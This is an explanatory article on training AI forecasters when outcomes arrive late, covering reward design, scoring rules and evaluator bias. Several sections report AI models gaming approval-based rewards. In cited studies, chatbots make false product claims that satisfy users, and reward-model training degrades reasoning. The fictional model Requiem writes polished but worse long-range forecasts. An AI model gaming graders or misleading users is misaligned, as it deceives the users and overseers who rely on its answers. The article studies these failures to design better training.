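# Training AI on forecasts and other tasks whose answers arrive late

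## Why late answers are a problem for training

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from text and then from grades. A person or a program grades the model's answers to questions, and training adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that earned high grades. This works best when the grader can check an answer immediately, as with arithmetic or computer code. Forecasts, investment calls and predictions about the effects of government decisions are harder to grade because the facts that settle them arrive months or years later. Developers still have good reason to train models on such tasks, since AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. But developers have to decide what to grade the answers against before those facts are known.

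### How a reward trains a model

Learning from grades is called reinforcement learning. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as an exchange between an agent, here the language model, and an environment, which responds to each answer with a reward, a single number that the model is trained to increase. In mathematics, the environment can be a short program that compares the model's answer with the correct one. No such program exists for advice or essays, so developers rely on human judgment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made its model GPT-3 more useful to its users. People ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings in reinforcement learning. Since people cannot read every answer, developers commonly train another model, the reward model, on a sample of human judgments and use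 it to grade the answers.

Training repeats a loop of answering, grading and adjusting, and a whole run can finish in days, so a grade that takes a year to arrive comes too late to be used in it. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), a study of training on long documents, reports runs of 100 steps with 1,024 answers in each, or about 100,000 graded answers. A small model completed such a run in about 22 hours and a larger one in about 50. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, a much bigger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 processors. Updates are also frequent when people supply new judgments during training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated both the reward model and the trained model about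 once a week.

### Outcomes, resolution and the Brier score

The outcome is the part of what happened that answers the question; many papers call it ground truth. Resolution means both the moment when someone establishes and records the outcome and the rule for recording it. For example, *OpenForecaster*, a project that trains a small model on questions drawn from the news, includes a question about who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The resolution criteria name the official announcement by Ukraine's parliament as the source, fix the date, and require the full name as it appears in the announcement. The recorded answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. The horizon is the time between giving an answer and its resolution, so a model that answered on 1 July had a horizon of 16 days.

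A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains nothing. Later events can still serve as forecasting questions for that model, even if the trainer has long known the results. A question set is therefore a fair test for only some models. The questions in *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* suit models with a cutoff before October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, showed leakage, meaning it had been exposed to information about the outcomes that it was not supposed to have.

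Most work on forecasting grades a probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that parliament will confirm Svyrydenko. Parliament does, so the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If parliament had chosen someone else, the score would have been (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Before any training in forecasting, the open model Qwen3-32B did hardly better than that, scoring 0.2472 on 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026, *Future-as-Label*).

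Training increases the reward, but lower Brier scores are better, so trainers use the negative of the Brier score as the reward. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this and gives the lowest possible reward, −1, to any answer without a valid probability. A forecaster gets the highest reward on average by stating the probability it believes.

Several forecasting projects use an algorithm called GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each answer. For example, the model might give four answers to the Svyrydenko question, with probabilities of 20%, 50%, 60% and 90%. After her confirmation, the rewards are −0.64, −0.25, −0.16 and −0.01, and their mean is −0.265. Subtracting the mean leaves −0.375, +0.015, +0.105 and +0.255. Training makes answers with a positive number more likely and answers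 with a negative number less likely, in proportion to the size of the number, then moves on to the next question. *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe from the company Thinking Machines, goes through 1,024 questions twice in this general way, 16 at a time.

### What becomes visible at resolution

Forecasts, investment calls and policy predictions all resolve late, but they leave very different things on the record when they do.

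Among tasks whose answers arrive late, forecasts give the clearest results to grade. Anyone can look up whether parliament confirmed Svyrydenko by 17 July, for example. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, since events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes the outcomes used in this training as "very noisy (and delayed)", and OpenForecaster's developers point out that bad reasoning can still reach the correct answer to a yes-or-no question and earn a reward. Luck matters even over a whole tournament, such as the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says luck plays a large part in every contest of this kind. Over thousands of questions, most of the luck averages out.

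A trainer who rewards each investment call by its return will mostly be rewarding luck. For example, a fund might have to decide whether to buy shares in a chipmaker today and hold them for a year. The return at the end of the year reflects both the quality of the call and everything else that moved the price. Suppose that good calls beat the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, and that results are normally distributed around this average with a standard deviation of 30 points. A good call would still do worse than the market about 43% of the time, and it would take about 144 independent calls for the average advantage to be two standard errors above zero.

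A policy prediction concerns the effect of a decision by a government or organisation, and that effect can't be observed directly because only one option is carried out. Consider a version of an example from Astral Codex Ten: if a city cuts its police budget by a fifth, how much higher or lower will crime be next year than if it had kept the budget unchanged? Nobody will observe crime under the option the city rejects. Comparing cities that cut with cities that did not is only a partial substitute, because the circumstances that led to the decision may also affect the result. In the blog's election example, voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may then stay bad for the same reasons. A forecast of a weak economy after a Democratic win could therefore be accurate without showing what the win caused. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have the same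 problem because they can pay out only on what somebody can observe.

How much a trainer learns by waiting depends on the task. If the model makes forecasts, the trainer eventually sees the whole outcome. If it gives investment advice, the trainer sees a very noisy outcome. If it gives policy advice, the trainer sees the result of the policy that was adopted, but never the result of the alternative.

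### The argument in four premises

An early statement of the difficulty is *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reasoning. It says that gathering outcome data for multi-year forecasting and for policy is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". It also says that the measures developers can use do not fully separate things that seem good from things that are good.

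1. Training must assign the reward before anyone knows the outcome.
2. The evaluator, whether a person or a model, then has only the answer and its own beliefs to judge by.
3. Features of an answer that have nothing to do with its accuracy can move those beliefs.
4. Training strengthens whatever moves them.

So the model learns to look right. Whether it also learns to be right depends on how often the two coincide.

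Premise 1 holds in practice, though not by logical necessity. Turtel and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards has so far been limited to tasks where a program can check the answer at training time. *OpenForecaster*'s developers call predicting future events "too slow a feedback loop", because the answers take at least weeks to arrive. If a trainer asks ten thousand five-year questions on the same day, the grades all arrive five years later, when the model is obsolete and has had only one round of correction. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) describes the same problem for human forecasters, who get few rounds of predicting, checking and improving on questions that take many years to resolve.

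A favourable grade given under premise 2 is approval. It depends on the answer's plausibility, which is the evaluator's estimate, when the grade is due, of how likely the answer is to be right. An evaluator can catch a wrong date, a botched calculation or a neglected precedent, and rewarding answers without such errors should make forecasts better. But Turtel and colleagues point out that a language model acting as the evaluator re-evaluates the same information the forecaster already had, and may pass on its own biases. It also cannot give credit for anticipating an event that it does not know about.

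There is experimental evidence for premises 3 and 4. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on a reward that stood for human approval with training on actual correctness. Under the correctness reward, the models became more accurate, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Under the approval reward, approval rose much more, and people also accepted wrong answers more often. On question answering, the correctness-trained model often gave explanations so unconvincing that evaluators marked themselves unsure. The same problem can arise when a reward model judges the answers instead of a person. In *DeepSeek-R1*, training against a reward model for helpfulness led to answers that the reward model rated highly but that did worse on complex reasoning. The researchers could measure the gap between approval and correctness in these experiments because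 they knew the correct answers, but nobody can measure it for a ten-year forecast until ten years have passed.

The Svyrydenko example shows why premise 4 does not require bad intent. Suppose a grader scores the four answers on 1 July, before the vote. The 20% answer has the best-written rationale (the written reasoning that accompanies a forecast), so the grader gives it 9 out of 10 and gives the others 5, 5 and 6. The mean is 6.25, which puts the 20% answer 2.75 above it, and training makes that answer more likely even though it was the worst of the four. Turtel and colleagues apply the adjustment to all the text of an answer, including the reasoning, so with a grader like this one their procedure would reinforce the fluent writing style as well as the wrong number. Approval gaming here means raising approval in ways that do not make the answer more accurate, whether or not the model intends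 it.

Training on approval works fairly well where the easiest way to look right is to be right. It works less well where accuracy is hard to achieve and polish is easy, as in long-range forecasting. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun imagines such a case in 2032. A fictional model called Requiem has received outcome-based rewards only for forecasts that resolved within about a month; a reward model graded its longer forecasts on the spot. Its forecasts for the next few weeks are excellent. Its three-month election forecast reads better than any of them but turns out worse, even on intermediate questions that its short-range record suggests it should have got right. In the story, Requiem was largely capable of forecasting well at three months, but its training had never given it a reason to. This thought experiment isn't evidence about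 existing models, but it does show that a model can do well on short questions and still have the failure that the four premises describe.

### Where each remedy intervenes

The proposed remedies address different premises, and two of them make premise 1 false. The first is to train on events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff and have since resolved. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines, describes how the forecasting company Mantic did this with about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. The second is to wait for the answer. Han and colleagues keep the wait to a day. Their system stores each forecast, looks up the outcome the next evening, and then computes the reward and updates the model.

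Premise 2 fails when market prices or forecasts from other people or models are available, because the evaluator then has something to judge by besides the answer and its own beliefs. A grade based on these is a stand-in score, which is computed before resolution from something other than the outcome. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes starting this way, by training a model to predict prices on the betting site Polymarket, and later switching to real resolutions.

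Better evaluators don't affect the first two premises, but they weaken premise 3 because their beliefs are harder to change with anything except good evidence. Ought favoured a version of this in which people check each step of the reasoning instead of judging the finished answer. Premise 4 has no remedy of its own, because reinforcement learning works by strengthening whatever earns the reward.

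## What happens when a forecast is graded before its outcome is known

A trainer who cannot wait for outcomes can instead reward forecasts that an evaluator rates highly. This works as long as whatever raises the grade also makes forecasts more accurate. Research in psychology and economics, much of it older than language models, suggests that detail, confidence and agreement with the evaluator's opinion can raise a grade without improving accuracy. Data from a forecasting tournament suggest that length can too.

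### What sways an evaluator who cannot check

People tend to find an event more likely when they hear a story about how it could happen. In April 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked half of a group of students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked the other half for the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood that year. The earthquake version cannot be more likely, because every flood that fits it also fits the simpler description. But the students gave it an average of 3.1%, against 2.2% for the flood alone.

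That July, 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, made the same error. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the causal link. When a description names a cause, people consider how likely the effect would be given that cause, and this higher probability raises their estimate for the two together. To test the explanation, they asked students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the share fell to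 29%.

A rationale is often a story of this kind. It can give good reason to believe a forecast by supplying evidence, but an invented chain of events can also make the forecast seem more plausible. If a model predicts that relations will be suspended and says an invasion will trigger this, the evaluator may trust the forecast more, even though relations could be suspended for many other reasons. According to Tversky and Kahneman, thinking in scenarios also makes outcomes that follow from a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. Comparing answers side by side doesn't reliably help. In another of their problems, 76% of students ranked a combination of two events as more likely than one of those events alone, even though both were in the same list.

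Confidence also impresses people. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Paul Price and Eric Stone showed college students two fictional financial advisers' estimates of how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. They also credited more confident advisers with more correct judgments, even when this was false, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

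This preference weakens when people can see who was right. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, advisers who were confident but inaccurate received low credibility ratings. When feedback on accuracy was unavailable or costly, however, people relied on confidence and were less likely to check confident advice. Anyone who grades a five-year forecast today has no such feedback. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) did find that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. But if a trainer hired only reflective evaluators, the model could learn to sound moderately confident about everything, including events that the evidence makes nearly certain.

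Agreement with the evaluator is harder to detect from outside, because it depends on what the evaluator already thinks. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective judgment. The economist Robin Hanson sets out the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss wants to know some number X and has a rough estimate, B. An employee can work to get a better estimate. If nobody will ever learn more about X, the boss can only reward the employee for reporting something close to B.

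This can work as long as the employee knows nothing about the boss's errors. Suppose that pay falls with the squared distance between the report and B, and that the boss's errors average out to zero. Then the employee's best guess at B is the same as their best guess at X, so an honest report is the best paid. This is no longer true once the employee can find out what the boss thinks. If the employee's research points to a 70% chance of some event but the employee knows the boss believes 40%, the best-paid report is 40%. If the boss is equally likely to believe 40% or 70%, the best-paid report is 55%. The employee also has a reason to spend time studying the boss instead of the question.

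A boss in this model should therefore hide B until the last possible moment. Hanson objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear, and suggests they do so to show dominance or to look good to their own superiors. Even a trainer who wanted to hide B would find it hard, because the forecaster learns something about the evaluator's beliefs from every grade, and a training run can contain 100,000 grades. If the forecaster and the evaluator are versions of the same language model, the forecaster may be able to guess the evaluator's opinion from the start.

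Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive contracts so that workers stay honest. In reply, Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that under an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker both makes an effort and reports truthfully. So judging without outcomes doesn't by itself produce yes-men. Much depends on how the evaluator turns its opinion into a reward. The simplest method, giving a higher grade to a more plausible answer, encourages conformity.

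### How well ratings of rationales track accuracy

These studies show that an evaluator can be misled, but not how often this happens with real forecasts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, measured how often it does, using data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In the last season, forecasters on a parallel platform read selected rationales and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. The raters had already forecast the same questions, and they saw each rationale without its probability. The analysis covers 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales.

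The researchers measured each forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with that of the recent crowd, which they defined as the median of the 11 preceding forecasts on the question. A forecast that beat the crowd got a positive number. The comparison adjusts for some questions being harder than others.

The average rating of a rationale had a correlation of only .07 with accuracy, but .62 with the square root of its word count. Taking the square root gives each extra word less weight as the rationale gets longer. The raters' preference for longer rationales did not help them find accurate forecasts, since the correlation between length and accuracy was −.03 in this sample and even weaker in the tournament's larger set of 55,463 rationales.

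The raters gave higher marks to factual and concrete rationales, which tended to accompany more accurate forecasts, and lower marks to gut feelings and oversimplification, which tended to accompany less accurate ones. But they misjudged how much each feature mattered. Karvetski and colleagues used length and 50 patterns of reasoning to predict first the ratings and then the accuracy. Length had the largest weight in predicting ratings but a slightly negative one in predicting accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest predictor of a poor forecast, yet it barely affected the ratings. These raters favored confidence less than Price and Stone's students did, but training a model on their ratings would still do little to reduce its overconfidence.

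Suppose a trainer uses ratings like these to pick the best of 100 rationales. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If ratings, accuracy and length are jointly normal, the expected gain in accuracy or length is 2.5 times its correlation with the rating:

Accuracy: 2.5 × 0.07 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations

Length: 2.5 × 0.62 ≈ 1.6 standard deviations

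The trainer would get much longer rationales and barely better forecasts. Reinforcement learning repeats a similar selection at every step, so the effect on length would build up. Even 0.18 may be too optimistic, because the ratings mainly separated the worst rationales from the rest. Within the top third of ratings, accuracy did not differ significantly with rating.

The correlation of .07 is low partly because the noise in single outcomes pulls any correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts towards zero, however good the raters are. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged over many forecasts by the same person, the correlation between ratings and accuracy rose to .40 across 141 forecasters. But noise is unlikely to explain the whole imbalance between the gains in accuracy and length. If the true correlation for single forecasts were three times as high, at .21, choosing the highest-rated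 of 100 rationales would raise accuracy by about 0.5 standard deviations and would still raise length by 1.6.

Raters did better in a second dataset, whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. Participants rated each rationale by how much it helped them update their own forecasts. Across 42,809 rationales, these ratings had a correlation of .19 with accuracy. However, the square root of the word count was again the strongest single predictor of a good rating, at .53. The same calculation gives a gain of about 0.5 standard deviations in accuracy and 1.3 in length.

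### Training on immediate ratings and on hindsight

The tournament data show what evaluators like, but nobody trained a model on those ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained models on immediate ratings in a setting where they could check the results. They also tested a remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator learns how the model's advice turned out before grading it.

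Their argument starts from two ways of valuing a conversation between a user and an AI adviser:

Foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from a world model's beliefs P(s | w)

Here E means the average, s is the state of the world, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. U is the benefit the user can expect, which depends on z because the user's state of mind determines what they do next. A world model predicts what happens in the world, and w is the information it has. The adviser can change z by what it says, but it cannot change w if the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

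For example, suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot falsely claims that a certain set has it, and the shopper is now 90% sure and ready to buy. If a suitable television is worth +1 to the shopper and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If a world model is given the true resolution, the hindsight value is −1. Training on the foresight value would therefore reward the chatbot for a false claim that the hindsight value penalizes.

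Liang and colleagues built three tasks of this kind, in which a chatbot advised a user on products, restaurants or online courses. The chatbot could see a table with three options, their prices and eight features of each. The user, played by a larger language model, had to ask about the features. True utility was 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option failed to meet the user's requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid, so a user who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option cost $1,000 scored 0.67.

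In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings gave the small model Llama-2-7b an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71, because its customers mostly bought the wrong product. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave a lower satisfaction rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18.

The researchers then tried two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8b, on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person talked to one version, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

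| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, and a difference appeared only when people found out what they had bought. A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot trained on hindsight, and might even have chosen the other one.

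### Why simulated hindsight does not settle a forecast

During training, a language model simulated what the user would do and what would result, and the evaluator used this simulation to grade the conversation. No real person bought anything or waited for a delivery. If a good simulation could replace a real outcome, trainers could grade a ten-year forecast in seconds.

But the outcomes in these experiments were hidden facts about products, not future events. When the chatbot gave its advice, a table already listed whether a television had 8K resolution. To simulate a vote that parliament will hold next month, the world model has to predict the result, and its prediction may be wrong in the same ways as the forecast the trainer wants to grade.

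Suppose the real chance that parliament will confirm Svyrydenko is 90%, but the world model estimates it at 60%. It simulates the vote many times, and she wins in 60% of the simulations. If the trainer rewards the forecasting model with the negative Brier score on these simulated votes, the forecast with the highest average reward is 60%. Against real votes, that forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.18, twice as bad as the 0.09 for a forecast of 90%. The training would teach a forecasting model that had correctly worked out 90% to answer 60% instead.

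Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do less harm than errors in the user's beliefs, because the adviser can't influence the world model's errors. They support this with a test in which Llama-2-7b served as its own world model. It simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model, but true utility still reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings. This is good evidence that hindsight simulation removes the reward for persuasion, but weaker evidence about forecasting, where an accurate picture of the future is missing. And although the adviser can't persuade the world model, it can still learn what the world model tends to predict.

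Their mathematical result has a similar limit. They prove that when an evaluator sees N steps of what follows, the error from leaving out everything later is at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ). Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later benefits count for less, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible benefits per step. The bound shrinks quickly as N grows, so a long enough simulation leaves out almost nothing that matters. But the bound doesn't cover mistakes in the steps that the evaluator does see. The researchers say that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for complex, long-running processes.

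Simulated hindsight is therefore a stand-in score. It is useful when the evaluator lacks facts that already exist. For example, it can reveal that a model misstated the fees of a fund it recommended, but not whether the fund will do well.

### Accurate on short questions, impressive on long ones

A trainer might grade forecasts against real outcomes when those arrive soon, and grade the rest before their outcomes are known. Requiem, the fictional model in Arun's story, was trained this way, and its long-range forecasts were more polished than its short-range ones but less accurate.

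The story is plausible because a model can see how far away a question's deadline is. If rewards are based on outcomes for questions about next week and on a reward model's scores for questions about next year, the highest-scoring model is accurate on the first kind and impressive on the second. The rewards don't push it to apply the same habits to both. A user who judged Requiem by its record would also be misled, because at first the record covers only short-term questions.

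Arun describes this as a problem of elicitation, which means getting a model to use abilities it already has. In the story, the user suspects this because the errors don't resemble those of a model at the limit of its abilities. More training in forecasting next week's events would do little for a model with this problem, since it is already good at that. Arun proposes recursive forecasting, which would reward each forecast for matching the model's next one, but he notes that it would not help if the model simply wanted to please its evaluator.

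In real models, habits from one task can spread to another. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8b only on shopping conversations and then tested it on HaluEval, a benchmark that measures how well models recognise made-up information. Accuracy on the question-answering part fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings, but was 58% after training on hindsight ratings. In a model trained like Requiem, outcome rewards on short questions could improve its long forecasts, or approval on long questions could make its short ones worse. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

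### The signal in a rationale and whether it would survive training

The case for grading rationales is stronger than it appears from the human ratings. Karvetski and colleagues described sixty patterns of reasoning, including the use of past frequencies, oversimplification and whether the rationale fits the stated probability. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, score each rationale from 0 to 2 on every pattern, then used a statistical model to combine the scores into one number. Over 55,463 forecasts, this number correlated with accuracy at .19. When they averaged it across each forecaster's rationales for a whole season, the correlation was .51.

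These correlations are large for this field. In a comparison across seasons, the combined score predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season did, with average correlations of .16 and .13. Past accuracy was clearly better at predicting a forecaster's overall accuracy, with a correlation of .70 compared with .55 for the combined score. But a past record takes weeks or months to build up, while GPT-4o needed only the text. On the rationales that people had also rated, the machine score had a correlation of .23 with accuracy, compared with .07 for the human ratings. That comparison slightly favors GPT-4o, because it was given the stated probability and the raters were not.

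The score was much better at finding bad forecasts than excellent ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. From the lowest group to the third lowest, the average result against the crowd improved from −0.13 to −0.04. It improved by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and by 0.02 within the top three. A trainer could use such a score to throw out careless forecasts, but it would be little help in choosing between two careful ones.

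*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes adding a reward for good reasoning to the reward for outcomes. Experts would compare pairs of rationales, and a reward model would be trained on their choices. Language models already grade reasoning in evaluations. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), for example, Claude Sonnet 4 judged how well other models combined evidence, turned it into a probability and recognised uncertainty.

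The correlations come from people who had no reason to tailor their writing to GPT-4o, but a model rewarded for a high score can raise it either by reasoning better or by writing as if it had. One of the sixty patterns, extreme confidence, applies when a forecaster says that an event "will" or "will not" happen. A model can avoid those words and keep the same overconfident probability. The pattern with the largest positive weight is agreement between rationale and forecast, and a fluent model can write a fitting rationale for any number. Past frequencies are harder to fake only if the grader looks them up.

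A score can become a worse measure of reasoning even if the reasoning itself gets no worse. Suppose the score is the sum of two independent parts, the quality of the reasoning and how well the wording suits the grader. If the standard deviation of the wording part is half that of the quality part, the score has a correlation of .89 with quality. If training leads some answers to tailor their wording to the grader far more than others, so that the wording part's standard deviation is three times that of the quality part, the correlation falls to .32.

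The human study by Liang and colleagues offers some evidence that this happens. People's immediate satisfaction correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. The study had about 100 people per chatbot, so a weak correlation could have gone unnoticed, and it tested shopping advice rather than forecasting.

Part of the signal might survive. During the tournament, the organisers trained a random group of forecasters in probability, and the group's rationales then scored higher on statistical reasoning and use of facts. So teaching people to reason better raises the score. Karvetski and colleagues say that their findings are correlational and don't show whether raising a forecaster's score improves their reasoning. Even if the relationship held fully, a model whose rationales already scored in the middle third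 would have little accuracy left to gain.

The risk is smaller if the grade for reasoning only supplements a reward for outcomes, since a model that wrote well but predicted badly would still lose reward when the outcomes came in. On a ten-year question, the grade would be the only reward. Trainers may have other reasons to use approval there, such as discouraging a model from influencing the events it predicts, but improving accuracy is a poor reason. It is safer to use the sixty patterns to score the rationales without using the scores as a reward. Scoring all 55,463 rationales cost about $400, so a developer could afford to score every forecast. The developer could then set aside the weakest forecasts and check, as questions resolve, whether the scores still predict accuracy.

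## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

Once a question has resolved, a trainer can grade the forecast with a formula that uses only the stated probability and the outcome. Neither anyone's opinion of the forecast nor the style of the rationale affects the grade. The choice of formula matters, because some formulas reward a forecaster for exaggerating.

### Why an honest report scores best

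A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. Glenn Brier published the Brier score in *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. Standard references on the general theory are Leonard Savage's *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971) and Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007).

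A reasonable-looking scoring rule can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a trainer penalizes each forecast by its distance from the outcome, so that a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for an honest forecast but only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

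Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, removes this incentive. If q is the true chance and p is the report, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) depends only on the event, so the forecaster can't change it unless the forecast influences what happens. The term (p − q)² is zero when the report equals the true chance and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If the true chance is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25 for reporting 90%.

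The main alternative is the log score, for which higher is better:

Log score = o × ln p + (1 − o) × ln(1 − p)

If an event has a true probability q and a forecaster reports p, the expected logarithmic score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This is highest where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only when p = q. For example, if the true chance is 70%, reporting 70% scores −0.61 on average, while reporting 90% scores −0.76.

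Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster gave the correct outcome the higher probability, is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who reports 51% gets the same credit as one who reports 99%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends against using it as a primary measure on yes-or-no questions.

Even the Brier score can stop being proper if a trainer averages it carelessly. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this problem on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as no. If the event happens, the forecast for those two weeks makes up the whole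 score. If it doesn't, the same forecast makes up only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who reports p for two weeks and 0 afterwards therefore has an expected score of:

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is lowest at p ≈ 74%, although the forecaster believes 10%.

A trainer who averaged repeated forecasts on each question in this way would teach a model the same exaggeration. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also ask a model about each event on several dates before it resolves, but they avoid the problem by giving each forecast its own full reward.

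### How many outcomes it takes to tell two forecasts apart

Propriety is a promise about averages, and single outcomes vary a great deal around them. When the true chance is 70%, a report of 90% beats a report of 70% on seven questions out of ten. It has the worse average only because it loses by more than it wins:

| | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for reporting 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
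| Brier score for reporting 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Extra cost of reporting 90% | −0.08 | +0.32 |

The average extra cost is 0.7 × (−0.08) + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.04. The two possible values are 0.40 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.183. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.183/√n. The average cost of 0.04 equals two standard errors when:

n = (2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 84

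The same calculation for reports of 70% and 75% gives an average extra penalty of 0.0025 and a standard deviation of 0.046, so n is about 1,340. In general, n = 16q(1 − q)/(p − q)², so halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. Even with 84 questions, the forecaster who reports 90% would get the better score about 2% of the time.

Good models can differ by this much. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* compares trained models with OpenAI's o1 on 1,265 questions from Polymarket. One trained model beat o1 by 0.011 in Brier score, a statistically significant difference. Another beat it by 0.010, which was not statistically significant.

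Asking a model the same question many times doesn't help much, because all its answers share one outcome. In the recipe from Thinking Machines, the model makes 64 forecasts on each question over the run, which gives 65,536 graded forecasts but only 1,024 outcomes. Even if the questions were independent and all had a true chance of 70%, 1,024 outcomes would be too few to separate 70% from 75% by two standard errors. The questions are not independent either, since one football match can supply three of them, one for each team's win and one for a draw.

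Training can still work because a model applies the same habits to many questions. If it exaggerates by 20 points on every question, about a hundred outcomes will reveal the error. A 5-point overestimate that occurs only on questions about central banks will hardly show if the training set has just forty of them.

The noise also makes a training run hard to monitor. Thinking Machines reports 1 minus the Brier score on 256 questions held back from training. For Qwen3.8-27B, this measure rose from 0.800 to 0.829 over the run, but it fell from 0.826 at step 64 to 0.807 at step 96. A developer who judged the run at step 96 would have seen only about a quarter of the final improvement.

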